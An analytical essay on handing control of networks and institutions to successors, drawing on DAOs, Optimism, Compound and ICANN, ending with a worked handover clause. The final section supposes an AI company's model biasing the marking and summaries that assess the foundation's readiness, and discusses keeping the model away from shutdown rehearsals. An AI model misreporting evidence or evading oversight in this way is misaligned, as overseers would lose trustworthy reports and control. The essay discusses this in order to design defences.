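
Of the 48 DAOs, 44 had no protection against a late rush of votes, and 15 had nobody who could stop a harmful proposal. Seven, including Uniswap, had both weaknesses and also let people vote with newly bought tokens.

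The ability to stop a proposal seems to matter most. Pahari and colleagues looked at ten attempts to capture a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party was able to block the proposal. But at Yuan Finance somebody had a veto and didn't use it, so whoever holds the veto also has to be watching the proposals.

Making voters lock up their tokens also helps. None of the DAOs in the sample that required this had suffered such an attack. But many holders dislike tying up their money, so they let an intermediary lock up the tokens and receive the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the votes at Curve, a large trading protocol. Founders who adopt a lock-up should therefore check again a year later who has the votes.

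Before the handover, the founders could pay an outside team to submit a proposal that looks harmful but does nothing, and see whether voters notice it in time. If voters miss it, the founders have found this out with only some embarrassment. A rehearsal like this is harder to fake than a count of accounts, which doesn't help because the Golden Boys alone had 29.

### When the successor is never ready

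A holder can also use this list to keep control forever, because checking against it will nearly always reveal a problem. Founders could promise to leave once half of the eligible tokens are registered to vote, which sounds modest. Only four of the 36 DAOs that require registration had reached that level, and two of those four register tokens automatically.

The Optimism network shows how hard it is to tell caution from delay. OP Labs' *The Endgame for Decentralization in the OP Ecosystem is Stage 2*, written before the fault proofs opened, called for every rollup to reach stage 2 and looked forward to making "that journey next year". In November 2026 L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet* still listed the network at stage 1. The foundation and the security council can together change the code immediately, without giving users time to leave. Token holders help elect the council and can veto ordinary upgrades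 if enough of them vote, but they don't directly control the upgrade process.

Caution may well be right. Under Buterin's failure-rate model, a rollup should stay at stage 1 unless its software is extremely reliable, and Optimism's software keeps changing. L2BEAT counts about seven changes a year to the most critical code, the latest on 24 September 2026. About six weeks after that change, L2BEAT calculated that 52% of recorded thefts through code bugs had hit code younger than Optimism's was then. This is a reason to be wary of new code, although the figure doesn't account for how much of the code in use is new.

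However, the holder also decides when to change the code. If it must wait six months after each important change before handing over control, and it makes one every two months, the handover will never happen, even though each postponement will look responsible. To prevent this, the holder could agree to a final period in which it only repairs faults and someone else decides what counts as a repair.

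Optimism's retreat in August 2024 is a good model for an honest delay, because Optimism named the faults, proposed repairs and set a date for reopening. If a holder says only that "the community isn't ready", nobody can show that the claim is wrong.

It also matters whether anyone can fix the weakness that the holder cites. Founders can add a rule against late votes in a few weeks, but they can't make thousands of people care about software upgrades. If turnout is still low after several years, waiting longer probably won't help. The founders could then hand over powers that don't depend on turnout, such as the 30-day exit that stage 2 requires, which one careful user can use even if nobody else votes.

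## Keeping faults correctable after the handover

Some faults are found only after the old holder has left. The software may contain a bug, the successor's rules may leave nobody able or willing to deal with a problem, or the trigger may depend on a number that no longer makes sense. Replacing code, changing rules and updating a number usually require different people and procedures, so a handover can leave one of these faults easy to correct and another almost permanent.

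### Nine days at Compound

Compound pays rewards in COMP to people who lend and borrow through it. In September 2021, more than a year after the founders handed control to token holders, Proposal 62 set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September. A mistake in the new code let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

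According to Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token*, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, first thought that about 280,000 COMP, then worth $92.6 million, were at risk. Nobody could stop the payments. A small group could pause new deposits and loans but not the rewards, and any change to the code took at least seven days: two for review, three for voting and two for the timelock. On 3 October somebody used a function open to everyone to move another 202,000 COMP from a reserve into the faulty contract, which brought the total at risk to about $162 million.

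Within hours of the discovery, a community developer submitted Proposal 63, which would have temporarily switched off the rewards. It passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but the developer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software that relied on claiming COMP. Proposal 64, which took effect on 8 October, stopped the overpayments without breaking that software. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported six days later that users had returned 163,000 COMP and still held about 200,000 that they shouldn't have received. Another 130,000 had never left the contract. The unreturned tokens were worth about $66 million at the price Leshner first used.

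Leshner no longer had power over the code, so he appealed to the people who had the money. *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) reports that he offered to let them keep 10% as a reward and warned that anyone who kept everything would be reported to the tax authorities.

The seven-day wait was meant to let users withdraw before a hostile upgrade took effect. They had $18.5 billion on deposit that October. If an attacker who won a single vote could otherwise have changed the code at once and taken all of it, the wait was worth its $66 million cost as long as the attack it prevented had more than about a 0.4% chance of happening. The comparison is rough, since a worse bug would have cost more. Still, the founders could have let somebody pause the rewards within minutes and kept the seven days for other changes, because stopping a payment is much less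 dangerous than redirecting one.

According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, Leshner argued that communities needed a better process for making changes, not that they were unfit to run such a protocol. He had a point, because a delay protects users only if someone reads the code before the change takes effect. Proposal 62 was public for eight days before it took effect, and nobody voted against it.

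Compound's rules delayed the repair, but the rules of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, helped to undo a theft by delaying the payout. In June 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ETH from the fund but could not withdraw the money for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write new network software that returned the money, and most of the network adopted it on 20 July.

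### ICANN's community and its unused powers

The Empowered Community replaced the US government as the check on ICANN's board in October 2016, and it appears never to have overruled the board. Its first formal act, in 2017, was to approve a new board committee that nobody opposed. Domain Incite's *Empowered Community makes first symbolic exercise of power* described this as a test of whether the procedure worked. Much of its business since then has been routine. In June 2026 the Empowered Community Administration, which handles its paperwork, recorded that nobody had petitioned against the next budget for the IANA functions. The latest letter in ICANN's log, from December 2026, confirms the choice of a director.

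| Date | What members of the community tried to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Approve a new board committee | Approved |
| Early 2020 | Inspect ICANN's records on the sale of .org | ICANN refused |
| June 2025 | Make the board reconsider its delay of an accountability review | Too few organisations joined |
| June 2026 | Reject a bylaw that paused several reviews | No other organisation joined |

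An unused power can still be useful, because directors may behave better if they know the community could remove them. The two failed petitions are more worrying, because they concerned the reviews that were supposed to find faults in ICANN itself.

ICANN's bylaws required a review of its accountability every five years. The third one reported in May 2020. ICANN's board postponed the fourth by a year in 2024 and then indefinitely in May 2025 (Murphy, 2025, *ICANN’s mighty overlord flexes on transparency*). The board wanted to rethink the whole system of reviews first, and it had some reason to, since the reviews overlapped and took up a lot of volunteers' time. ICANN also hadn't finished carrying out the third review's recommendations. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents ordinary internet users and is one of the community's five members, asked the other four to join a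 formal objection but didn't get the two it needed.

By 2026 ICANN had fallen behind on three of its required reviews. The board responded by amending the bylaws to allow a pause of up to 24 months, according to ICANN's *Standard Bylaws Amendment*, and after public comments it added regular progress reports. ALAC's *Empowered Community Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, ALAC's chair, Zuck (2026), told the other members that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way".

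Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that none of them had joined by the deadline about a week later. The NRO, the organisation for the regional registries that hand out numerical addresses, had asked its members for their views, and its *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) says that nobody wrote in to support the petition. They may have agreed with the board, or they may not have followed a dispute about the timing of reviews.

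Silence favoured the board because the review schedule is in ICANN's "standard" bylaws, which the board can change unless the community rejects the change. A change to a "fundamental" bylaw needs the support of at least three of the five organisations, and no more than one may object. In the same month, the community met to discuss two fundamental changes, one of which would lengthen the interval between reviews of the committee of IANA customers from three years to five, according to a transcript from ICANN (2026). If the drafters had made the accountability reviews fundamental too in 2016, the same silence would have blocked the pause.

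Some insiders think the government would have done better. Crépin-Leblond (2026), in *ICANN Board Bylaws Amendments and matters relating to the Review of Reviews*, argued that NTIA would have intervened long ago. That is probably too confident, because the accountability reviews came from a separate 2009 agreement under which the government could do little except complain or withdraw. NTIA had more practical ways to insist on good work under its contracts, but those covered technical work. Its later contracts let it demand that ICANN correct faulty work within seven or ten working days. In March 2012 it cancelled a tender for the IANA functions because no bid was good enough, according to the trade publication BTW Media. ICANN won the second round, under a more detailed contract.

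Avri Doria, a former ICANN director, was more positive at the June 2026 meeting. She said she had taken part in several unsuccessful appeals to the community but was still glad the procedures existed. A group from across ICANN has since proposed keeping an accountability review every five years. Under ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026), the five years would start only once the board had dealt with the previous review, or a year after the board received it at the latest. The community could also postpone a review for a stated reason and period. The group was still working through 23 comments in August, according to ICANN (2026). The proposal would make postponement lawful and more open, but also easier to repeat.

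### Reforms left for later

ICANN was allowed to finish the Work Stream 2 reforms after the handover, and they took a long time. The working group began in June 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*, and ICANN's board approved its recommendations only in November 2019. Until then the bylaw on human rights had no force. Carrying out the recommendations took several more years.

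An important part of Work Stream 1 was even slower. The community wanted a standing panel of arbitrators for the Independent Review Process, in which outsiders decide whether ICANN has broken its own bylaws. ICANN named the panel's 12 members in September 2024, nearly eight years after the handover. It had first promised such a panel more than a decade before the appointments (Murphy, 2024, *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*). ICANN (2024) reported 99 applicants, so finding candidates wasn't the main difficulty. Before the handover ICANN had only committed to creating the panel, and afterwards nobody outside could withhold anything from ICANN until it had done so.

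Complainants could still bring cases while they waited, with arbitrators chosen for each case. They had filed more than 20 in 16 years, and ICANN had lost a fair number. But CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* points out that some applicants for new domain endings won their reviews and never got the endings. Cost is also an obstacle. According to Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute*, one group inside ICANN that challenged the board over the proceeds of domain auctions found that no other group could afford to join it. The Empowered Community can bring a case at ICANN's expense, but at the time of that dispute it had never done so.

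### The attempt to sell .org

ICANN's most serious test after the handover came from outside the organization. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, announced that it would sell the company that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. About ten million addresses ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices a few months earlier, and charities feared that an owner with investors to repay would charge more. They could not easily leave .org, because a charity that gives up its address also loses its email accounts and every link to its site.

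Under its contract with ICANN, the company that runs .org needed ICANN's consent to change owners. The Empowered Community had no vote on whether to give it. When one of the community's members asked to inspect ICANN's records on the deal, ICANN refused, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. The community could in theory have removed the directors, but that would have been a drastic way to object to one contract. BTW Media describes the community's powers as strong but narrow, which fits the .org dispute.

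On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse and warned that his office might act if it didn't. His office supervises charities in the state, and ICANN is a Californian non-profit. Two weeks later, ICANN's board withheld its consent. It objected to replacing a non-profit owner with one that answered to investors, and to the $360 million of debt in the plan. The board had been asking critical questions for months and might have refused anyway, but the letter made it much harder to approve the plan.

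The sale therefore failed because of a contract clause and California's supervision of charities, neither of which depended on the new community powers. Critics abroad had wanted ICANN to leave California. Staying there protected .org's users in 2020, but it also lets one state's elected attorney general put pressure on an organisation that serves the whole world, and a later attorney general might have worse reasons for doing so.

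### Uniswap's unused fee

A successor can also leave an initial setting unchanged for years even though its rules allow a change. Uniswap lets people trade tokens against pools that other users supply. In its second version, traders pay a fee of 0.3%, or $3 on a $1,000 trade, and at first the whole fee went to the suppliers. The code contained a switch that would send a sixth of the fee, or 50 cents on that trade, to the protocol instead. Holders of Uniswap's UNI token gained control of the switch in 2020 and left it off until December 2025.

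They discussed a fee several times. In May 2024 the Uniswap Foundation postponed a vote on a related plan after a stakeholder raised a new concern. They had good reasons to hesitate. Income from fees might have led the SEC to treat UNI as a security, and suppliers who earned less could move to a rival that had copied Uniswap's code. The founders' company, Uniswap Labs, had already begun charging a separate fee in October 2023 to people who traded through its website.

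The SEC closed its investigation of Uniswap Labs in February 2025. That November, the company and the foundation proposed "UNIfication", a plan to switch on the protocol fee, end the website fee and destroy 100 million UNI. The plan passed with about 125 million votes in favour and 742 against.

The old setting may not have been a fault, since suppliers benefited from it. But such a lopsided vote suggests that holders were waiting for the legal danger to pass and for the founders to make a proposal. Founders who leave a setting "for the community to decide" may in practice be choosing it for the next five years. They could instead give each important setting an expiry date, so that the successor has to vote to keep it. However, a good setting might then lapse by accident if turnout is low.

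### Numbers that go out of date

A trigger's threshold can still matter after the handover, because it may also determine when a remaining power ends or a duty applies. The US Constitution has guaranteed a jury in many civil cases worth more than $20 since 1791, when that was a substantial sum. US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 since the early 1970s. Prices have risen about sevenfold since then, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions than intended, and banks file more than 20 million reports a year.

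Inflation makes a threshold in dollars easier to reach, while better training methods make a threshold in computing power easier to avoid. Suppose a charter ends the founders' veto when a network earns $10 million a year. If prices rise by 3% a year, $10 million in ten years will be worth only $7.4 million in today's money, so a veto that ends then will end when the network is about a quarter smaller than the founders intended.

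A formula can keep a threshold current if people know in advance why it will become outdated. Under a US law passed in 2000, companies had to notify the government of mergers worth more than $50 million, and since 2005 that figure has risen with national income. It reached $126.4 million in 2025. The adjustment requires no annual decision that anyone could lobby over. No comparable index exists for how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power.

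The alternative is to let somebody change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. In California, SB 53 only requires a state department to recommend updates every year, and they take effect only if the legislature acts. The Commission can keep up with the technology more easily, but it could also raise the threshold to spare a particular company. For the same reason, the holder in a private promise should not be able to change the threshold alone.

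### What repairs cost

Each way of keeping faults correctable also gives the old holder a possible way back.

| Remedy | Faults it suits | Main cost | How the old holder could regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power that expires | Bugs that need a response within hours | Users may be unable to withdraw during a pause | By filling the emergency committee |
| Scheduled review | Bad rules and outdated numbers | Takes time, and is easy to postpone | By supplying the reviewers and most of their evidence |
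| Amendment by a set majority | Bad rules and outdated numbers | A high majority protects faults, and a low one weakens every safeguard | By keeping enough votes |
| Leaving or copying the system | Any fault, for the people who can move | Splits the users | By leading the new version |

An emergency power is safest if it can only stop things. After Compound's bug, the newsletter of the voting service Tally discussed a fast-track vote with a shorter delay and a higher threshold. With the threshold at a million votes, Proposals 63 and 64 would both have qualified. But Beanstalk had a similar fast track, which let a two-thirds majority act after one day. The attacker with the borrowed votes used it to take the money, which would have been impossible if the fast track had allowed only a pause.

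Lido, which pools users' ETH for validators' deposits, has a good example of such a limit. A committee can pause withdrawals once, for a few days, to give token holders time to vote on a repair. The power lapses after about a year unless the token holders renew it, so the committee can't keep it just because they do nothing. But a yearly renewal can easily become a formality, and if the holders forget to renew the power, nobody will be able to pause withdrawals in the next emergency.

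Compound's users also discussed a ready-made way to reverse a flawed upgrade. Reverting is quicker than writing a repair, but it restores everything in the old version, including powers that the founders had given up. When Optimism switched back in August 2024, one approved party regained its exclusive role for about a month. A switch back should therefore have its own time limit, after which the newer version returns unless the successor votes against it. This is also risky, because the newer version may still contain the bug.

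Scheduled reviews need a penalty for missing the date, which ICANN's lacked. For example, the bylaws could have barred the board from raising its fees until the overdue review had begun. Too severe a penalty would do harm when the delay is justified, and would let a group that controls the reviewers demand concessions from the successor by threatening to delay the review. The old holder often has the best-informed staff, so it may end up guiding the review even without a formal vote.

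The majority required for amendments is harder to choose. Suppose the founders keep 20 of 100 tokens and 25 of the other 80 usually vote, for 45 votes in all. With a simple majority of 23, the others can make a repair over the founders' objections, but the founders need to win over only three of them to take back control. With a two-thirds majority of 30, the founders need ten allies, but the others can't repair anything without the founders' consent. In the original rules for its trust, Anthropic tried to ease this problem by raising the required majorities over time. Another option is to exclude the founders' tokens from votes on the founders' own powers. The software should enforce this, because a promise not to vote can fail when the company changes hands, as Steemit's did.

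People can exercise the right to leave without anyone's agreement, but it helps only those who notice the fault in time and have somewhere to go. Lenders can move their money to another protocol within minutes. A charity can't take its .org address to another registry, and a copy of the root zone does little good unless most of the world's computers use it. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival, but they can't copy the company's model unless it has published the weights.

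Copying the whole system can repair almost anything, so it is also the easiest way for founders to regain control. Ethereum's founders had no formal power to reverse the theft from The DAO, but they supported a new version that reversed it, and most of the network followed them. People who thought nobody should rewrite the ledger kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, which split the network in two. Users could judge the change for themselves because the code and the ledger were public. A founder who wants successors to be able to make repairs this way should publish everything needed for a working copy before leaving, since successors may be unable to get it later.

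## Writing the clause: a worked example

Suppose a company runs a digital identity network that 40 million people use to prove who they are to banks, employers and public offices. The company has promised to hand control to a foundation whose nine board members the users elect. The foundation has a small staff but has never run the network. The wording below is simplified, and a real clause would need a lawyer who knows the governing law.

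### The powers and the tests

> 1. On handover, the company gives the foundation the power to write the network's rules, change its software, and appoint and dismiss its operator. The company also hands over the signing keys and everything needed to build a working copy. It keeps no veto. An emergency committee that the foundation appoints may pause the network for up to 72 hours but may not change it.

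The clause lists every power because Anthropic's promise to its trust covered only a majority of board seats. The committee can only pause the network, a limit that Beanstalk's fast track lacked.

> 2. Control passes when the foundation has passed three tests in the same year.
>
> (a) Casework: its staff decide disputed identity cases, such as two people claiming one account, and outside reviewers mark the decisions.
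>
> (b) Security: an outside team tries to steal the foundation's keys and fails.
>
> (c) Self-government: the board has had no empty seat all year, no group under common control cast 20% or more of the votes in the last election, and the voters blocked a harmful proposal that outsiders submitted as a test.

The tests exclude the number of users because it affects how much damage a bad handover would do but not whether the foundation is ready. They also exclude turnout, because it was high in Compound's disputed vote. The company can't change the test results by redesigning its product, as Meta could when it limited Marketplace listings.

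Precise tests encourage people to focus on meeting them and neglect everything else. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who may try to hit one when the team needs something else. A bonus for being voted the most valuable player is vaguer and harder to game. The foundation's clause therefore adds a general standard, but puts the burden of proof on the company so that it can't use the vagueness to stall.

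> 3. The panel may refuse a foundation that passes all three tests only if the company proves some other serious danger to users. If a test no longer measures what the parties intended, the panel chooses a replacement.

The second sentence comes from a dispute between Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil, whose contract tied the price of jet fuel to a published oil price. After the government began regulating oil prices in the 1970s, the published price stopped following the market, and the court declined to choose a different index. Scott and Triantis suggest that the words "any other appropriate index" would have helped.

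### Margins and holding periods

Suppose the reviewers can mark 400 cases a quarter, and both sides agree that the foundation is ready for casework if it decides at least 95% of cases correctly. If the pass mark is 380 correct decisions, a foundation slightly below the standard will pass about half the time by luck.

Laboratories have the same problem when they check whether a product meets a limit. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international laboratory accreditation association ILAC, puts the risk of a wrong pass at up to 50% when there is no margin. A margin equal to the measurement's 95% uncertainty reduces the risk to under 2.5%. Police need a similar margin before they issue a speeding ticket.

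For 400 cases the margin is a little over two percentage points, which raises the pass mark to 389. A foundation slightly below the standard now passes only about 2% of the time. But a good foundation that decides 98% of cases correctly passes 89% of the time, whereas it would almost always pass without the margin. Any margin against wrong passes causes more wrong failures. JCGM (2012), the joint committee that writes international guides on measurement, treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. The parties should make that choice before anyone takes a measurement, as ILAC expects of laboratories, because the same result can pass with one margin and fail with another.

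The foundation should also have to keep up its performance, since a single good quarter may not last. Compound's opponents were far ahead until the last half-hour of the vote. The simplest rule would require 389 correct decisions in each of four consecutive quarters, but the good foundation would pass only 63% of the time. Totaling the whole year's decisions works better, because with 1,600 cases the uncertainty is half as large and the pass mark can fall to 1,538, or 96.1%. The foundation slightly below the standard still passes about 2% of the time, and the good one is almost certain to pass.

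> 4. To pass test (a), the foundation must decide at least 1,538 of 1,600 cases correctly over four consecutive quarters, with at least 380 correct in each. During that year the company may not change the tests or cut the foundation's funding.

The quarterly minimum prevents three good quarters from hiding a terrible one. The clause's last sentence is there because a holding period also gives the holder time to interfere. The economists Calomiris and Herring wanted a delay for a different reason. They proposed bank bonds that turn into shares when the market value of the bank's shares falls too low compared with its debts. They used a 90-day average to give managers time to raise money before the trigger fired.

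### Combining the three tests

Sampling luck is only one source of error. The reviewers may also choose easy cases, or the attackers may be less skilled than real thieves. Suppose that, with all these errors included, each test passes an unready foundation 10% of the time and a ready one 90% of the time.

If the tests err independently, an unready foundation passes all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, and a ready one passes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. If passing two of the three is enough, the unready foundation passes 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the same formulas for patients who take several tests for one disease. They warn that the formulas assume independence and that real test results may be correlated.

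Suppose all three tests rely on the company's activity log. In 5% of cases, a fault in the log makes an unready foundation pass all three tests, and in another 5%, a fault makes a ready one fail all three. In the remaining cases, the tests err independently, just often enough that each is still wrong 10% of the time overall.

| Rule | Unready passes, independent errors | Ready passes, independent errors | Unready passes, shared log | Ready passes, shared log |
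|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% | 5.0% | 80.8% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% | 19.2% | 95.0% |

If the tests' errors were independent, requiring all three would make a wrong pass 100 times less likely than requiring only one. Because the tests share a log, requiring all three only halves the risk. A fourth test that used the same log would hardly help. Reducing the log's fault rate from 5% to 1% would lower the chance of all three tests being wrongly passed to about 1.1%, even if each test remained as unreliable as before.

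The two-of-three rule's good results in the table depend on the assumption that an unready foundation is weak in every respect. Suppose instead that it is good at casework and elections but careless with its keys. If the tests' errors are independent, it would pass at least two tests 83% of the time and all three only 8%. A majority rule suits three tests of the same weakness, but the foundation should have to pass every test when each one measures a different weakness.

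The strict rule is also safer if the tests are repeated. Over five yearly rounds with independent errors, a foundation that is weak in every respect has a 13% chance of passing at least once under the two-of-three rule, but only a 0.5% chance under the strict rule, which requires all three. A ready foundation that wrongly fails the strict rule can try again the next year, and its overall chance of passing within the first two rounds is 93%.

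> 5. The foundation must pass all three tests. Each test uses separate records, and at least one uses only evidence that neither the company nor the foundation supplies.

McDonald (2013), in *Contingent capital with a dual price trigger*, examined a bank bond with a similar feature. The bond turns into shares only if both the bank's share price and an index of financial companies are low enough. A bank would find it much harder to move the index than its own share price.

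### Who decides, and by when

> 6. A panel of three decides within 60 days of the end of each year, whether or not anyone asks it to. A named engineering academy appoints the members, and neither party may dismiss them. Either party may appeal to an arbitrator within 30 days, but only for fraud, bias, a serious departure from these instructions or a failure to give reasons. The arbitrator has 45 days to decide.

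The panel acts without a request because the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on could only check a declaration that OpenAI chose to make. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's guide to contracts that may have to survive advanced AI, explains why the clause should name an appointing body. An expert named in the contract may have died, retired or acquired a conflict of interest by the time of the dispute. If the contract names no appointing body and the parties can't agree on an expert, the process may break down. The four grounds of appeal are examples O'Keefe gives of when British courts might overturn an expert's decision.

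The foundation might win the expert's decision and still have to sue to enforce it. To avoid this, the company should deposit the keys with an independent agent when it signs. The agent would release them once the panel had certified the foundation and any appeal had failed. A deposit is safer than a promise like Steemit's, which failed when the company was sold.

The clause also needs a backstop date, but if the handover on that date is automatic, the figures in the table no longer apply. If the foundation is still unready, it takes control anyway, so the chance of a premature handover rises from 0.1% or 2.8% to 100%. If there is a 20% chance that the foundation will still be unready on that date, the overall risk of a premature handover is at least 20%, however strict the tests are.

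> 7. If the panel has not certified the foundation within six years of signing, the company continues to run the network at cost. Any profit pays for the foundation's preparation. The panel repeats the tests every six months, once the foundation has shown what it has changed.

The deadline takes away the company's profit but, unlike Ethereum's difficulty bomb, doesn't cripple a network that has no successor ready. Under this clause, an unready foundation that took eight more rounds of tests would have a 0.8% chance of being wrongly approved if the tests' errors were independent. If the tests shared the faulty log, and each round carried a separate risk of the fault, the chance would be 34%. The panel should therefore check its sources of evidence before each new round.

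### Rehearsal, a way back and a review

> 8. Before the panel certifies the foundation, the foundation's staff run a parallel copy of the network for 90 days. They also practise dealing with a stolen key and a long outage. The foundation's rules for electing and removing its board take effect at least a year before the handover.

The parallel run is modelled on the best test in the internet handover. *Verisign/ICANN Final Report on Parallel Testing of Post-Transition Root Zone Management System* (2016) records that the old and new systems gave identical results for all 208 change requests. By the rule of thumb for records with no errors, this puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4% per request. The identity network could test 300,000 requests, which would lower the limit to one in 100,000 if all the results matched. But a full copy of the network's data would give thieves a second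 place to steal 40 million people's details, so the company should use volunteers' data.

The clause adds the drills because ordinary requests don't test how an emergency would be handled. The board rules take effect early so that the foundation can try them before the handover, which ICANN's community could not do.

> 9. For two years after the handover, if identity checks are unavailable for more than four hours in a week, the panel may put a stand-in operator in charge of daily operations for up to 90 days. The foundation keeps its other powers.

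ICANN has a similar arrangement for companies that run domain endings. The contract text in Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* allows a transfer after four hours of downtime a week in the service that finds websites, or 24 hours in the one that shows who registered a name. According to Law Insider's *Emergency Escalation initiated by ICANN*, ICANN contacts the operator at a tenth of the limit, or 24 minutes for the service that finds websites. Domain Incite's *ICANN takes over gTLD after Whois failures* reports that ICANN used the procedure to move the ending .nowruz to another operator, Nominet. That case was easy because .nowruz had barely a dozen addresses. A stand-in serving 40 million users would need a contract, equipment and practice before the handover.

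The stand-in should be an outsider. Optimism's return to its previous operator did no harm, but a company that regretted its promise to hand over control could benefit from an outage that gave control back to it.

> 10. An outside review begins two years after the handover and every three years after that. The foundation may not raise its fees while a review is overdue. The company has no vote on changes that follow from a review.

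The penalty is there because ICANN's board could postpone its accountability review without losing anything.

The parties may also need to change the clause before the handover, for instance if a new law bans private identity networks. O'Keefe discusses clauses that oblige the parties to renegotiate when circumstances change, and points out that who has the stronger position depends largely on what happens if the talks fail. Here the panel should decide if the parties haven't agreed after 90 days. If the old terms lapsed instead, the company could keep control by refusing every offer.

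### The same clause at an AI company

Now suppose the company makes AI models and has promised the foundation control over which ones it trains and releases. In the casework test, the foundation's staff decide whether models are safe to release. The company's own model writes the cases, marks the answers and summarises the records for the panel.

The company can still list the powers, name an appointing body, deposit the keys and set dates for the backstop and the review, because these steps don't depend on measurement. The margin and the holding period no longer give the same protection, because they guard against random errors, but a biased marker makes the same mistake every time.

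Suppose the foundation is right in just under 95% of cases, and the model marks 40% of the foundation's wrong answers as correct. The foundation's measured score is then about 97%. Over 1,600 cases, it reaches the pass mark of 1,538 about 98% of the time, compared with 2% when the marking is accurate. A larger sample would make this wrong result more likely. If people re-mark 200 of the answers the model accepted, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake.

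Using several companies' models as markers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. If errors on the three tests of the foundation were equally correlated, an unready foundation would pass all three about 4% of the time instead of 0.1%.

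Kohli's models are no longer the best available, and sentence puzzles are very different from safety decisions. But better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Even two different kinds of automated judge made many of the same mistakes in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). People make overlapping mistakes too, though on Kohli's main set of sentences the human annotators counted as 5.8 independent votes by the same measure.

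All this assumes that the errors are unintentional. If the model has a reason to influence the result, the 10% error rate for each test is no longer a safe assumption either. At least one of the three tests should therefore use cases that people wrote and marked without the company's models. The panel also needs its own access to the original records, as METR's staff have at Anthropic, because the model's summaries may leave out the evidence that matters.

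The rehearsal is more reliable than the other tests if people can see the result for themselves. For example, the foundation's staff could order the company to stop a running model while an inspector in the data centre checks that the machines have stopped. The model should not be used to plan the rehearsal or have access to its date.

The terms for returning control need the most change. Few outsiders could run an AI company's systems at short notice, and returning control to the company would reward it even though its model produced the misleading evidence. It would be safer to pause new training and releases for up to 90 days while existing services continue. The panel could use that time to repeat the tests without the model's help.
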